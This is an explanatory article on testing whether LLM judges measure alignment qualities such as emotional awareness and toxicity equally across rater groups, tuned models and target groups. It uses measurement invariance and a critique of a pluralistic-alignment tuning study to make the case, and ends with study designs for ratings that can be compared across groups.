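# Testing whether an LLM judge measures alignment equally across groups with different values

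## What it means for a judge to measure the same thing in every group

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of other models. The prompt names a quality such as toxicity, helpfulness or emotional awareness, and the judge's scores are used in place of human ratings. Many of these qualities are aspects of alignment, which is roughly how far a model behaves as people want it to. But people want different things, so even if a judge agrees well with one group of raters, its scores may mean something different for text written for or about another group. Measurement invariance, a concept from psychological and educational testing, rules this out by requiring that outputs of equal quality have the same distribution of scores in every group.

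### How an LLM judge works and how evaluators check it

In the basic setup described in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), evaluators combine the text to be judged with a context, usually a prompt template with instructions, and the model generates an evaluation from both. In rubric scoring, the judge reads one output and scores it on each line of a rubric, called a criterion, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two outputs and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Judges also answer yes/no questions, such as whether an article supports a given sentence.

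A judge using a rubric can score everything it reads too strictly or too leniently. A pairwise choice only orders two outputs, so strictness cancels out if it applies equally to both, but not if it applies to only one.

Researchers adopted LLM judges quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Less than 1% of the papers before 2023 used LLM judges, and 46% did in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, only 254 (37.4%) compared its verdicts with human judgments.

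Those who do check mostly follow the procedure that Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) set out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Several people rate each output in a validation set, the evaluators merge these ratings into a single "gold label", and they count how often the judge matches it. Many also report a correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, or Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

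κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies, some of which had judges score empathy or cultural sensitivity, and found the same few statistics in common use.

A typical case is *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems. Six annotators each labelled 30 model responses. The judge agreed with them in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (κ = 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90 comparisons (κ = 0.76). This judge therefore meets the usual standard, stated in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), that a judge is reliable when it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

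A high correlation with human scores is weak evidence that a judge's scores can be compared across groups, because correlation ignores the level of the scores. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, warns that a judge can correlate highly with human graders even if it is stricter or more lenient than they are by a large, constant amount. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured such offsets in twelve judges that scored 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with human scores all fell between .47 and .56, yet they differed in strictness by as much as 219 points. An offset that is the same for every output leaves the ranking intact. But if a judge is stricter only with one group's outputs, that whole group moves down, and correlations computed within each group would not reveal it.

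A judge can also agree with human labels because of surface features, such as length or register, rather than the quality it is meant to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only the surface form of a text. These reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. They conclude that high agreement is not evidence of a valid evaluation. If part of a judge's agreement with one population depends on length or register, there is no strong reason to expect that agreement to hold among people who write, or like to read, in another style.

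An agreement figure also depends on who the raters were, though it is easy to quote it as if it described the judge alone. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with three expert annotators per sample, and acknowledges that the human ratings may reflect the cultural and linguistic perspectives of a North American pool.

### Scores as measurements of something unobserved

Emotional awareness and toxicity are constructs, qualities that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and the number they use to measure it as the same thing. A judge's toxicity score is one attempt to measure toxicity, and it depends on assumptions that may hold for some texts and fail for others.

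Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height, treating a measured height as the true height plus an error. Errors that average out to zero for everyone do little harm, but the errors in heights reported on dating websites don't average out. They cite research by Toma and colleagues, who found that men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by a larger amount.

Suppose the men on a site average 178 cm and the women 165 cm, and that men add 3 cm to their height in their profiles and women add 1 cm. The profiles then average 181 cm and 166 cm, a gap of 15 cm. Thirteen of those centimetres are a true group difference, because the men really are taller, and the other two are a measurement difference. We can't tell how much comes from each by looking only at the averages. We have to compare people of equal height. A man and a woman who are both 172 cm tall appear as 175 cm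 and 173 cm.

Measurement invariance is the same comparison in general form. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the condition, which he credits to the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh. In the terms used here it is

F(X | quality, group) = F(X | quality)

X is the score, the bar means "given", and F is the distribution function, which gives the proportion of outputs that score at or below each number. Once an output's true quality is known, knowing its group does not help predict its score.

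A group's average score is a sum over quality levels, where each term is the average score the judge gives the group's outputs at that level multiplied by the share of the group's outputs at that level. Invariance is the right condition because it makes the judge's average score at each level the same for every group, so any gap between group averages must come from different shares, and so from a true difference in quality. Without invariance, a gap can come from the judge's scoring or from the shares. Equal averages don't show equal quality either, since a group with better outputs that the judge scores strictly can have the same average as a group with worse outputs that it scores leniently.

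The condition covers the whole distribution of scores. Meredith cares about more than the average because people with the same qualifications have different chances of selection if scores vary more in one group than in another. The same problem arises with a content filter that blocks everything above a toxicity score of 4. Suppose the correct score for every post in two groups is 3, and the judge's scores average 3 in both. The filter will still block more posts from the group whose scores vary more.

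Meredith also notes that invariance across one division of a population does not guarantee invariance across a finer one. A test may be invariant between men and women but not once each sex is split by age. Calling a judge invariant without specifying the groups is therefore incomplete. Because true quality is unobserved, testing for invariance requires a statistical model. Researchers usually test for configural, then metric, then scalar invariance, each stricter than the last.

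In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply Meredith's condition to AI evaluation. They add that if the condition fails, either the test is flawed or the construct itself differs between the groups. The second explanation is a real possibility for alignment.

### Three meanings of "group"

Meredith's grouping variable can be almost anything, and in work on LLM judges "group" has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

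A rater group is a population whose ratings serve as a standard, such as conservatives, Black Americans or clinicians. A judge fails to measure alignment equally when it reproduces one population's ratings more closely than another's. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show how early in an evaluation the choice of raters matters. To measure text that demeans social groups, an evaluator could ask sociolinguists, members of those groups or crowdworkers, and each brings something different to the task. Merging their ratings can hide how much better a judge matches one population than another. Suppose eight of every ten raters come from population A and two from population B, that members of each population agree among themselves, and that the two populations disagree about 30% of outputs. If the gold labels are set by majority vote, they always match A's verdict. A judge that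 copies A perfectly then agrees with 100% of the gold labels but only 70% of B's ratings, and the published figure is 100%.

Group-tuned models are fine-tuned (trained further) on the ratings or preferences of one rater group. Here the outputs are grouped by the model that wrote them. A judge fails when it scores one model's outputs lower than equally good outputs from another, perhaps because the first model has learned to write in a dialect or a brief style that the judge marks down. Researchers who compare a model tuned to conservatives with one tuned to liberals could then wrongly conclude that the tuning worked for only one population.

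A judge measures unequally across target groups (the people a text is about) when it flags an insult against one group and passes an equally hostile insult against another. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which studies LLMs that label hate speech, treats this as differential rater functioning, in which a rater is stricter in some conditions or toward some sub-groups than others. The traditional example is an examiner who is biased toward certain examinees. A content filter with this bias protects some people more than others.

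The same population can appear in all three roles. Black Americans may rate posts, supply the preferences that tune a model, and be the subject of the posts. Finding no bias in one role is not evidence that there is none in the others. For example, a judge might treat insults against Black and white Americans equally while judging both entirely by white raters' standards.

### Whose quality, and two senses of fairness

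A tape measure can in principle settle a person's true height, but there is no comparable instrument for alignment, and more data would not fully solve the problem. Guerdan and colleagues point out that raters may reasonably disagree about how helpful an answer is given its length, or about whether a comment is toxic in a given cultural context. In such cases more than one rating is correct and no gold label exists. When they had five commercial LLMs rate toxicity on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, the judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for more than one correct rating.

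For invariance the consequence is awkward. The condition compares outputs of equal quality, and equal quality may depend on whose standard one uses. Consider two replies to someone who has just lost a job, one frank and one gentle, with invented scores from 1 to 5:

| Reply | Raters in population A | Raters in population B | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, from a model tuned to A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
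| Gentle, from a model tuned to B | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The judge is flawless by A's standard, and the two-point gap between the replies is a true difference. If we instead match each reply on the ratings of the population its model was tuned to, both are worth a 4, and the same gap is a measurement difference of two points against B's model. More ratings would not settle which standard to use. Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes about how best to measure an agreed understanding of a construct from disputes about which understanding to adopt. They hold that the second kind are disputes about values and that people should argue them openly as such. That seems right here, because somebody has to choose the standard before anyone can do the statistics.

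A judge can be fair in two senses. Shared-standard fairness means that it applies one standard, named by the evaluators, evenly to every group. Own-standard fairness means that it reproduces each rater group's own standard equally well. Both take the form of Meredith's condition, but "quality" means quality by the named standard in the first and quality as the group in question sees it in the second.

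The choice between shared-standard and own-standard fairness depends on the purpose. Shared-standard fairness suits a hate-speech filter that has to enforce a single policy, or a comparison of several models on one scale. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the standard, and pooling ratings tends to make the largest population's standard the default. Own-standard fairness suits testing whether a model serves the people it was tuned for, but a 4 from A and a 4 from B are then no longer on the same scale, so they can't show which model is better overall. It would also let a population that tolerates abuse of outsiders set the standard for judging that abuse.

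A judge that sees only the text of the frank reply can give it only one score, which cannot match both one population's 4 and the other's 2. A score of 3 is off by one point for each population, so the errors are equal but the score is wrong for both. Own-standard fairness therefore has to require accuracy as well as equal errors. Where populations disagree about the same text, it also requires a prompt that tells the judge whose standard to apply.

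## One judge, two experts and models tuned to different groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's behaviour depends on who supplies the feedback. The researchers tuned models to the ratings of different populations and used one LLM judge to compare them. They found gaps between models tuned to women and to men, to liberals and to conservatives, and to White and to Black raters. Those gaps could come from the models or from the judge, and the study did not include the test of measurement invariance needed to tell the two apart.

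### How the groups rated the same responses

Between September 2024 and January 2025, the researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. They took prompts about gender from existing test sets and had Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small open model without safety filtering, answer them. To vary the answers, they sometimes told the model to reply as a certain kind of person, such as someone empathetic or someone who believes in patriarchy.

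Each participant rated five prompt–response pairs, drawn at random from 1,761, for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. This produced 5,475 ratings of each quality and 27,375 in all. Participants read a definition of each quality (emotional awareness was the model's ability "to correctly identify and consider the user's emotions"), then marked on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that the response had it. People who rated the same pair gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

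Ali and colleagues merged the five points of the rating scale into disagree, neutral and agree, then fitted an ordinal regression to estimate how ratings varied with gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country. The regression gives odds ratios, where odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. A ratio above 1 here means that a group tended to give higher ratings than the group it is compared with.

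| Raters compared | Quality | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 0.002 |
| Black with White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 0.001 |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 0.01 |

The abstract describes the second result as Black participants rating responses "44% higher", but the 44% is the increase in odds. If 40% of White raters agreed that a response was emotionally aware, an odds ratio of 1.44 would mean that about 49% of otherwise similar Black raters agreed. The abstract also gives 27.9% for conservatives on emotional awareness, but the regression's figure is 27.1%; 27.9% is its figure for sensitivity.

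These results show differences between people, and none involves an LLM judge. They are fairly good evidence that the populations apply different standards, because the responses each participant saw were randomly assigned.

### Tuning the models and scoring them

The researchers then tuned six copies of each of seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, making 42 tuned models in total. They tuned each copy on one group's ratings, using toxicity ratings for the female and male versions and emotional awareness ratings for the liberal, conservative, White and Black versions. The two groups in each pair contributed equal numbers of ratings.

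The tuning method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses. For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))

where y⁺ is the response that people rated better and y⁻ the one they rated worse. The term s(y) is the log-probability that the tuned model gives a response minus the log-probability that the original model gave it, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better-rated response.

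This formula uses only the order of the two ratings. If Black raters were more generous than White raters with every response, the two groups would produce nearly the same training pairs and so nearly the same models. The odds ratio of 1.44 therefore can't by itself explain why a Black-tuned model would behave differently from a White-tuned one. If the models do differ, either the groups ranked some responses differently or they happened to rate different responses.

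GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, scored the outputs. It gave toxicity a number anywhere from 0 to 1, and emotional awareness either a 0 or a 1. Averaged over the seven architectures, the gaps were:

| Models compared | Quality | Gap in judge's score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
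| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

Emotional awareness is scored 0 or 1, so a gap of 0.046 means the judge marked 4.6 percentage points more of the White-tuned models' responses as emotionally aware. The gap is small in absolute terms but large relative to the effect of tuning, since tuning on the whole emotional-awareness dataset raised the score by only 0.083 over the untuned models.

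Ali and colleagues describe the effects as consistent across the seven architectures. That is good evidence against a fluke in one model, but much weaker evidence against a fault in the judge, because the same judge scored all seven. If GPT-4o-mini scores Black-tuned outputs too low by some amount b, then each of the seven estimates contains b, and so does any weighted average of them. The p-values do not account for this error, and more test prompts would not remove it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that a larger sample reduces random variation but not systematic distortion by the judge.

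### The 85% agreement

The researchers checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, which most papers that use an LLM judge do not do. Two human experts independently assessed 50 randomly selected responses by the same criteria as the judge, and they agreed with it 85% of the time on average across both qualities.

Fifty is a small sample. If the figure rests on 50 independent judgments, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 92% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Treating the data as 200 independent judgments (50 for each of two experts on each of two qualities) would give an interval of about 79% to 89%, which is too narrow because two experts reading the same response tend to be right or wrong about it together.

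A bigger problem for comparing groups is that the 85% is an average across all the responses. At most, if all 50 responses came from the 42 group-tuned models, there would be barely more than one per model. Even if 25 came from White-tuned models and 25 from Black-tuned ones, the difference between the two agreement rates would have a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points, far larger than the 4.6-point gap to be explained.

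The paper does not report who the experts were, so we can't tell whose standard the 85% agreement reflects. It also does not report agreement separately for each tuned model or group, or how the researchers defined a match on the continuous toxicity scale. Depending on that definition, a judge's score of 0.2 and an expert's score of 0.3 could count as agreement or disagreement.

No second judge scored the outputs. The main text refers readers to a supplement for robustness checks, but the supplement contains scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. According to the supplement, these scores do not evaluate the tuning.

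The judge also had less context than the participants, who rated each response together with its prompt. The judge's toxicity prompt contained only the response. "Yes, they are" is harmless alone but can be vicious as an answer to a question about whether women are stupid. If one group's model tends to give short replies that depend on the question for their meaning, the judge will miss more of that model's toxicity.

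### How unequal errors could produce gaps of this size

For a judge that answers 0 or 1, the effect of its mistakes is easy to calculate. Sensitivity is the share of truly aware responses that the judge marks as aware, and specificity is the share of truly unaware ones that it marks as unaware. ("Truly" means by whichever standard the evaluators have chosen.) If θ is the share of a model's responses that are truly aware, then, by the formula in Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*,

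share marked aware = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose first that the judge makes the same errors on both models. Subtracting one model's share from the other's gives

judged gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

so the errors shrink the gap without changing its direction, as long as the judge does better than chance. With sensitivity and specificity both at 85%, the multiplier is 0.70, and a judged gap of 0.046 would imply a true gap of about 0.066. On this assumption Ali and colleagues understated the difference between the models.

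Now suppose the errors differ a little. In this invented example, each model writes 2,000 responses, of which exactly half are emotionally aware.

| | White-tuned model | Black-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Aware responses marked aware | 873 of 1,000 | 827 of 1,000 |
| Unaware responses marked aware | 173 of 1,000 | 127 of 1,000 |
| Share marked aware | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Judge's agreement with the truth | 85% | 85% |

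The true gap is zero, but the judged gap is 4.6 points, the same size as the White–Black gap in the study. Error rates that differ by 4.6 points produced this gap, with the judge slightly too generous to one model and slightly too harsh on the other. The last row shows that the judge is right 85% of the time on both models. Agreement alone would therefore not have revealed the problem, even if the experts had reported agreement for each group over thousands of responses. They would have had to count overly generous and overly harsh judgments separately.

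Toxicity scores are continuous, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but judge errors can still produce a gap. If the judge scored one in ten of the male-tuned models' responses 0.35 too high and made no other errors, the male average would rise by 0.035, which is the whole gap.

Fiedler found gaps like this when judges marked two models' answers to exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with an answer key. In mathematics the first model was actually ahead by 0.3 points, but one judge, Mistral Large, put it behind by 4.6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 7.8). An evaluator relying on that judge would have reported a significant difference where there was practically none. In biology the first model was ahead by 4.8 points, and the same judge put it behind by 12.7. The mathematics result is more worrying because Fiedler's warning sign, a difference between the models in the judge's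 sensitivity plus specificity, was not statistically clear there. The invented example above would also pass that check, since the sum is the same for both models.

GPT-4o-mini's error rates also seem to change with the models it judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared its verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. In each comparison, one answer came from Claude Opus 4. When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4o-mini agreed 74% of the time if that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50% if Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% if Qwen3-235B. These estimates are rough because each pair of models had fewer than 50 labelled comparisons, and choosing between two answers is a different task from scoring one. Still, the differences are several times larger than the 4.6 points in the example.

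The gaps in the tuning study may still be real. The judge's errors could equally have hidden part of a larger difference, and the study has no data to estimate these errors for any one group. But *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that some apparent advances may be artefacts of the evaluation, and a gap of four or five points from an uncorrected judge is easily small enough for that to be a real possibility.

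### Two explanations of the White–Black gap

One explanation is that White-tuned models really do identify and consider users' emotions better, and that any careful reader would notice. The White raters' rankings could have taught the skill better, for instance if those raters agreed with each other more, since inconsistent ratings give DPO a weaker signal. But the study reports reliability only for toxicity, where Black raters agreed with each other somewhat more than White raters did (Krippendorff's α of 0.44 against 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If agreement followed a similar pattern for emotional awareness, noisy ratings don't explain the difference.

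The other explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness is closer to that of White raters. The Black-tuned models would then have learned Black raters' standard as intended, and the judge would have given them lower scores for it. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that many Black Americans pay particular attention to how an AI system handles feelings and cultural differences, so it is plausible that Black raters' rankings reflect something a general-purpose judge overlooks.

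White-tuned and Black-tuned models did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.88). If the judge were biased against the Black-tuned models' writing style in general, it might also have rated them as more toxic. This makes a general bias less likely, though a narrower bias against emotional language remains possible.

However, tuning on toxicity ratings alone raised the judge's score for emotional awareness by 0.068, which was not significantly different from the 0.083 gained by tuning on emotional awareness ratings. Less toxic models may really be more emotionally aware, or the judge may be partly scoring politeness. Human raters also rated as toxic 20.8% of the responses they found emotionally aware, so they did not always treat the two qualities as opposites. If the judge does reward politeness, it will score models too low when they are tuned to people who think a blunt answer can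 be emotionally aware.

Deciding between the explanations would require human ratings of the tuned models' outputs. Black and White raters would both have to score responses from both kinds of model (a fully crossed design), without knowing which was which. If both groups rated the White-tuned responses higher, the outputs would differ by either standard and the judge would be right about the direction. If White raters preferred the White-tuned responses and Black raters the Black-tuned ones, the judge would be reproducing one population's standard. If neither group saw a difference, the gap would be an error unrelated to either group's values.

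A cheaper check needs no new raters, because the researchers have released their data. Anyone could run GPT-4o-mini on the original 1,761 responses and see whether its scores match White participants' ratings better than Black participants'. Movva, Koh and Pierson made a similar comparison for GPT-4's safety judgments in 2024. The check would be limited because the 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and because one untuned model wrote all the responses. If the scores clearly matched White participants' ratings better, that would be strong evidence for the second explanation, but equal agreement with both groups would not rule it out for the tuned models.

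Ali and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may miss cultural nuance, that both countries are Western and rich, and that conservatives, gender minorities and older adults are underrepresented. In *Data Curation for Pluralistic Alignment*, an earlier workshop paper on the same ratings, Ali, Kocak and colleagues had already named demographic imbalance as a difficulty. In the later paper, Ali and colleagues conclude that its limits "do not affect the core patterns". That seems fair for the differences between human raters, which do not depend on the judge. It is too confident for the differences between tuned models, because a judge that misses cultural nuance could produce such a pattern.

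## Choosing the groups and collecting ratings that can be compared

Ali and colleagues found gaps between tuned models, but the gaps are hard to interpret because Black and White raters, or liberals and conservatives, never scored those models' outputs. Collecting ratings that could show what the gaps mean starts with writing down the claim to be tested, because the claim determines who has to rate what.

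### Writing down the claim

To be testable, a fairness claim needs a score, a comparison, the groups and a sense of fairness. "This judge is fair to Black and White Americans" specifies only the groups. A testable claim of shared-standard fairness might be that when GPT-4o-mini scores replies for emotional awareness from 1 to 5, the average gap between White-tuned and Black-tuned models equals the gap in the scores a representative sample of American adults would give the same replies. An own-standard claim would be that the judge, when told whose standard to apply, matches Black raters' scores as closely as it matches White raters' scores. Testing the shared-standard claim requires one representative sample, while testing the own-standard claim requires enough raters from each population to estimate a separate set of averages for each.

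*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) lists 45 questions for users of LLM judges to answer in writing. Several concern groups, including who the evaluation is for, how the task affects different populations and whose values the criteria embed. The question about values is easy to skip. If a rubric defines emotional awareness as naming the user's feeling outright, it favours people who like that over people who prefer quieter signs of attention, and researchers can't detect this omission from ratings collected with the rubric.

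A claim about a group also has to be checked against that group's own ratings, because pooled ratings can mislead even when the groups are the same size. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an invented example in which two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall rate of 50% but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

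### Three ways to form groups

Demographics are a surprisingly poor predictor of how an individual will rate a given text, although most claims about fairness concern demographic groups and demographic questions are easy to ask.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict individual ratings. Their DEMO dataset combines five datasets in which 2,614 people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They gave the model either the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an ID number for the rater. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. For new people, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The small gain for people in the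 training data came mostly from those with a unique combination of attributes, which identified them just as an ID number would.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared how well three kinds of information about a rater predict new ratings: demographics, past ratings, and a "value profile", which is a description of the rater's values that a language model writes from the past ratings. Past ratings generally predicted best, followed by value profiles and then demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, a dataset of American opinion polls, where political affiliation was highly predictive. Because the profiles came from ratings, the result is only indirect evidence about values that people state in a questionnaire.

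Demographic groups can still matter for invariance. These studies predict individual ratings, whereas a comparison between groups concerns averages. If two equally large groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations on average, group membership explains only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Knowing a person's group would barely help predict their rating, but a judge that ignored group membership could still get the comparison between the groups wrong.

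A second way to form groups is by measured values. One common instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read short descriptions of people and say how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey includes a version with 21 descriptions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) uses that survey to compare the answers of ten language models with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how closely people's answers matched a model's, depending on the model. This was about as much as 15 social and demographic characteristics explained together, or more. Giving every country the same demographic make-up hardly changed the differences between countries. On the Portrait Values questions alone, however, country explained much less for most of the models.

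The study examines models' own survey answers, so it can't show which groups a judge will treat unequally. But it suggests that the grouping that matters depends on the questions, and that evaluators shouldn't assume that grouping people by country or demographics alone will be enough.

Grouping people by values also requires a questionnaire that measures values the same way across populations. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods, who found that value scales from the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Other researchers have found better evidence of metric invariance for the Portrait Values questions in Europe.

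The remaining option is to infer groups from the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues did this with DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, by clustering raters with similar value profiles. Two clusters were enough to preserve 60% of the usable information about raters, and they differed mainly in their tolerance for offensive language. When the researchers used four clusters, each demographic group was spread across them. A judge could therefore match the ratings of tolerant raters but not those of sensitive raters within every demographic group, and comparing demographic groups would not reveal the difference.

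Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, present a model that simultaneously finds classes of respondents and the questions that work differently between them. It assumes that most questions work the same way across classes, but it doesn't need to be told which ones do, and it doesn't need group labels. They caution that the classes need outside validation before anyone treats them as real populations. Small samples make this harder. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, found three factors in how 35 people sorted 140 moral statements, and they describe the structure as specific to that sample and set of statements.

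Inferring groups from ratings can be circular, because an algorithm that groups people by their ratings will find groups whose ratings differ, even if the differences are partly noise. Evaluators can avoid this by forming the groups from ratings of one set of outputs and testing the judge on another set. For most purposes it seems best to define the main groups by the populations the claim is about, add a short values questionnaire, and use inferred groups to look for differences that comparing the main groups would miss.

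Evaluators soon run out of raters as groups get narrower, whichever method they use. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education, which makes 144 combinations. Their data had about six ratings per text, so they never combined more than two attributes.

### Two layouts and the design that joins them

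In the judge-only layout, the judge scores outputs from models tuned to different groups on several criteria, without any human ratings. This can expose a criterion whose scores are out of line with the others. For example, if the model tuned to population B scores 0.2 points lower than the model tuned to population A on three criteria but 1.0 lower on a fourth, the fourth criterion may be working differently for B's model.

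But the judge-only layout can't detect a judge that is stricter with one group's outputs on every criterion. In the usual factor model, the expected score on criterion j is

expected score = intercept_j + loading_j × quality

If the quality of B's outputs rises by c and each of B's intercepts falls by loading_j × c, every expected score stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether B's outputs are better and the judge is stricter, or the outputs are worse and the judge is fairer. Wallin and Huang show that the same problem arises in their model, so they must assume that most questions work equally across groups.

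In the shared-output layout, every rater group and the judge rate the same outputs. This shows which groups' ratings the judge reproduces and how strict it is compared with each group. It doesn't test how the judge rates kinds of output that are missing from the set. For instance, if all the outputs come from one untuned model, a judge that marks down the style learned by group B's model will still pass the test.

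The fully crossed design suggested earlier for the White–Black gap joins the two layouts, because every rater group and the judge rate outputs from every model. The averages in this table are invented:

| Outputs from | Raters in A | Raters in B | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Model tuned to A | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Model tuned to B | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

The judge-only layout would include only the judge's column, where B's model scores 0.5 points below A's. A shared-output study of the untuned model would include only the top row, where the judge is within 0.2 points of both populations and so appears accurate. In the full table, raters in A score B's model only 0.2 points below A's, and raters in B score it 0.3 points above. The judge therefore underrates B's model relative to A's by 0.3 points according to raters in A and by 0.8 according to raters in B.

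Comparing gaps in this way removes any strictness that a rater group or the judge applies equally to all outputs, but not differences in how widely people spread their scores over the scale.

A judge can score every output, and the judges in Sunkavalli's essay study scored each one three times. One person can't rate them all, but it is enough if the members of each group cover every output between them. Each person rates a random selection of outputs from all the models, without knowing which model wrote which. If everyone also rates a small common set, evaluators can estimate how strict each person is. People and the judge should see the same material, including the user's prompt.

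### Criteria, calls and raters

Factor analysis needs at least three criteria for each construct, and four or more is better. With k criteria, the data provide k(k + 1)/2 variances and covariances, and a one-factor model must estimate k loadings and k error variances. Two criteria provide three numbers for four unknowns, so there is no unique solution. Three provide six numbers for six unknowns, which gives a solution but leaves no way to test whether one factor is the right structure. Four provide ten numbers for eight unknowns, which makes that test possible.

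Ali and colleagues collected one rating per quality, which is too few. Emotional awareness, for example, could be split into four ratings: whether a reply identifies the user's feeling, takes it seriously, adapts its advice to it, and uses a fitting tone.

Using several criteria helps only if the judge scores them separately. Halo occurs when a judge's general impression influences every individual score. It raises the correlations between criteria, so a factor analysis can find a single strong factor that reflects the judge's overall impression. In an exploratory test, Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in its own call halved halo. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), an evaluation tool, also uses one criterion per prompt for custom rubrics, because its judges performed substantially worse when a prompt covered several.

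*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides some evidence that separate calls may be unnecessary. Three LLM judges rated 5,003 output-criterion pairs, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call, and the main conclusions were the same. But those conclusions concern the judges' accuracy, cost and shared errors, and a judge that sees the whole rubric at once can be just as accurate on each criterion while its errors are more correlated across criteria. Separate calls are therefore still the safer choice for factor analysis, and they increase the cost by much less than they increase the number of requests. Human raters also show halo, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges' halo exceeded that of trained people, so it makes sense to vary the order of the criteria for human raters or divide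 the criteria among them.

The judge must also stay the same throughout. Sunkavalli tested five changes of model version, and all of them shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If evaluators score group A's outputs before such a change and group B's afterwards, the shift will look like a difference between the groups. Scoring the outputs in mixed order prevents this, and rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts.

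Evaluators need to keep each human rater's individual ratings, along with an ID and the answers that place the rater in a group. Merged labels hide disagreement within a group, which can be large. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that two experts judging the same pair of replies disagreed about half the time. Without IDs, evaluators also can't tell a strict group from one that happens to include a few strict people.

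For the same reason, the number of people matters more than the number of ratings. Suppose strictness varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each person's ratings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.9. A group produces 2,000 ratings whether 10 people rate 200 outputs each or 100 people rate 20 each. But the difference between two group averages has a standard error of about 0.23 points with 10 people per group and 0.08 with 100. A true difference of 0.2 points would usually go undetected with 10 people per group.

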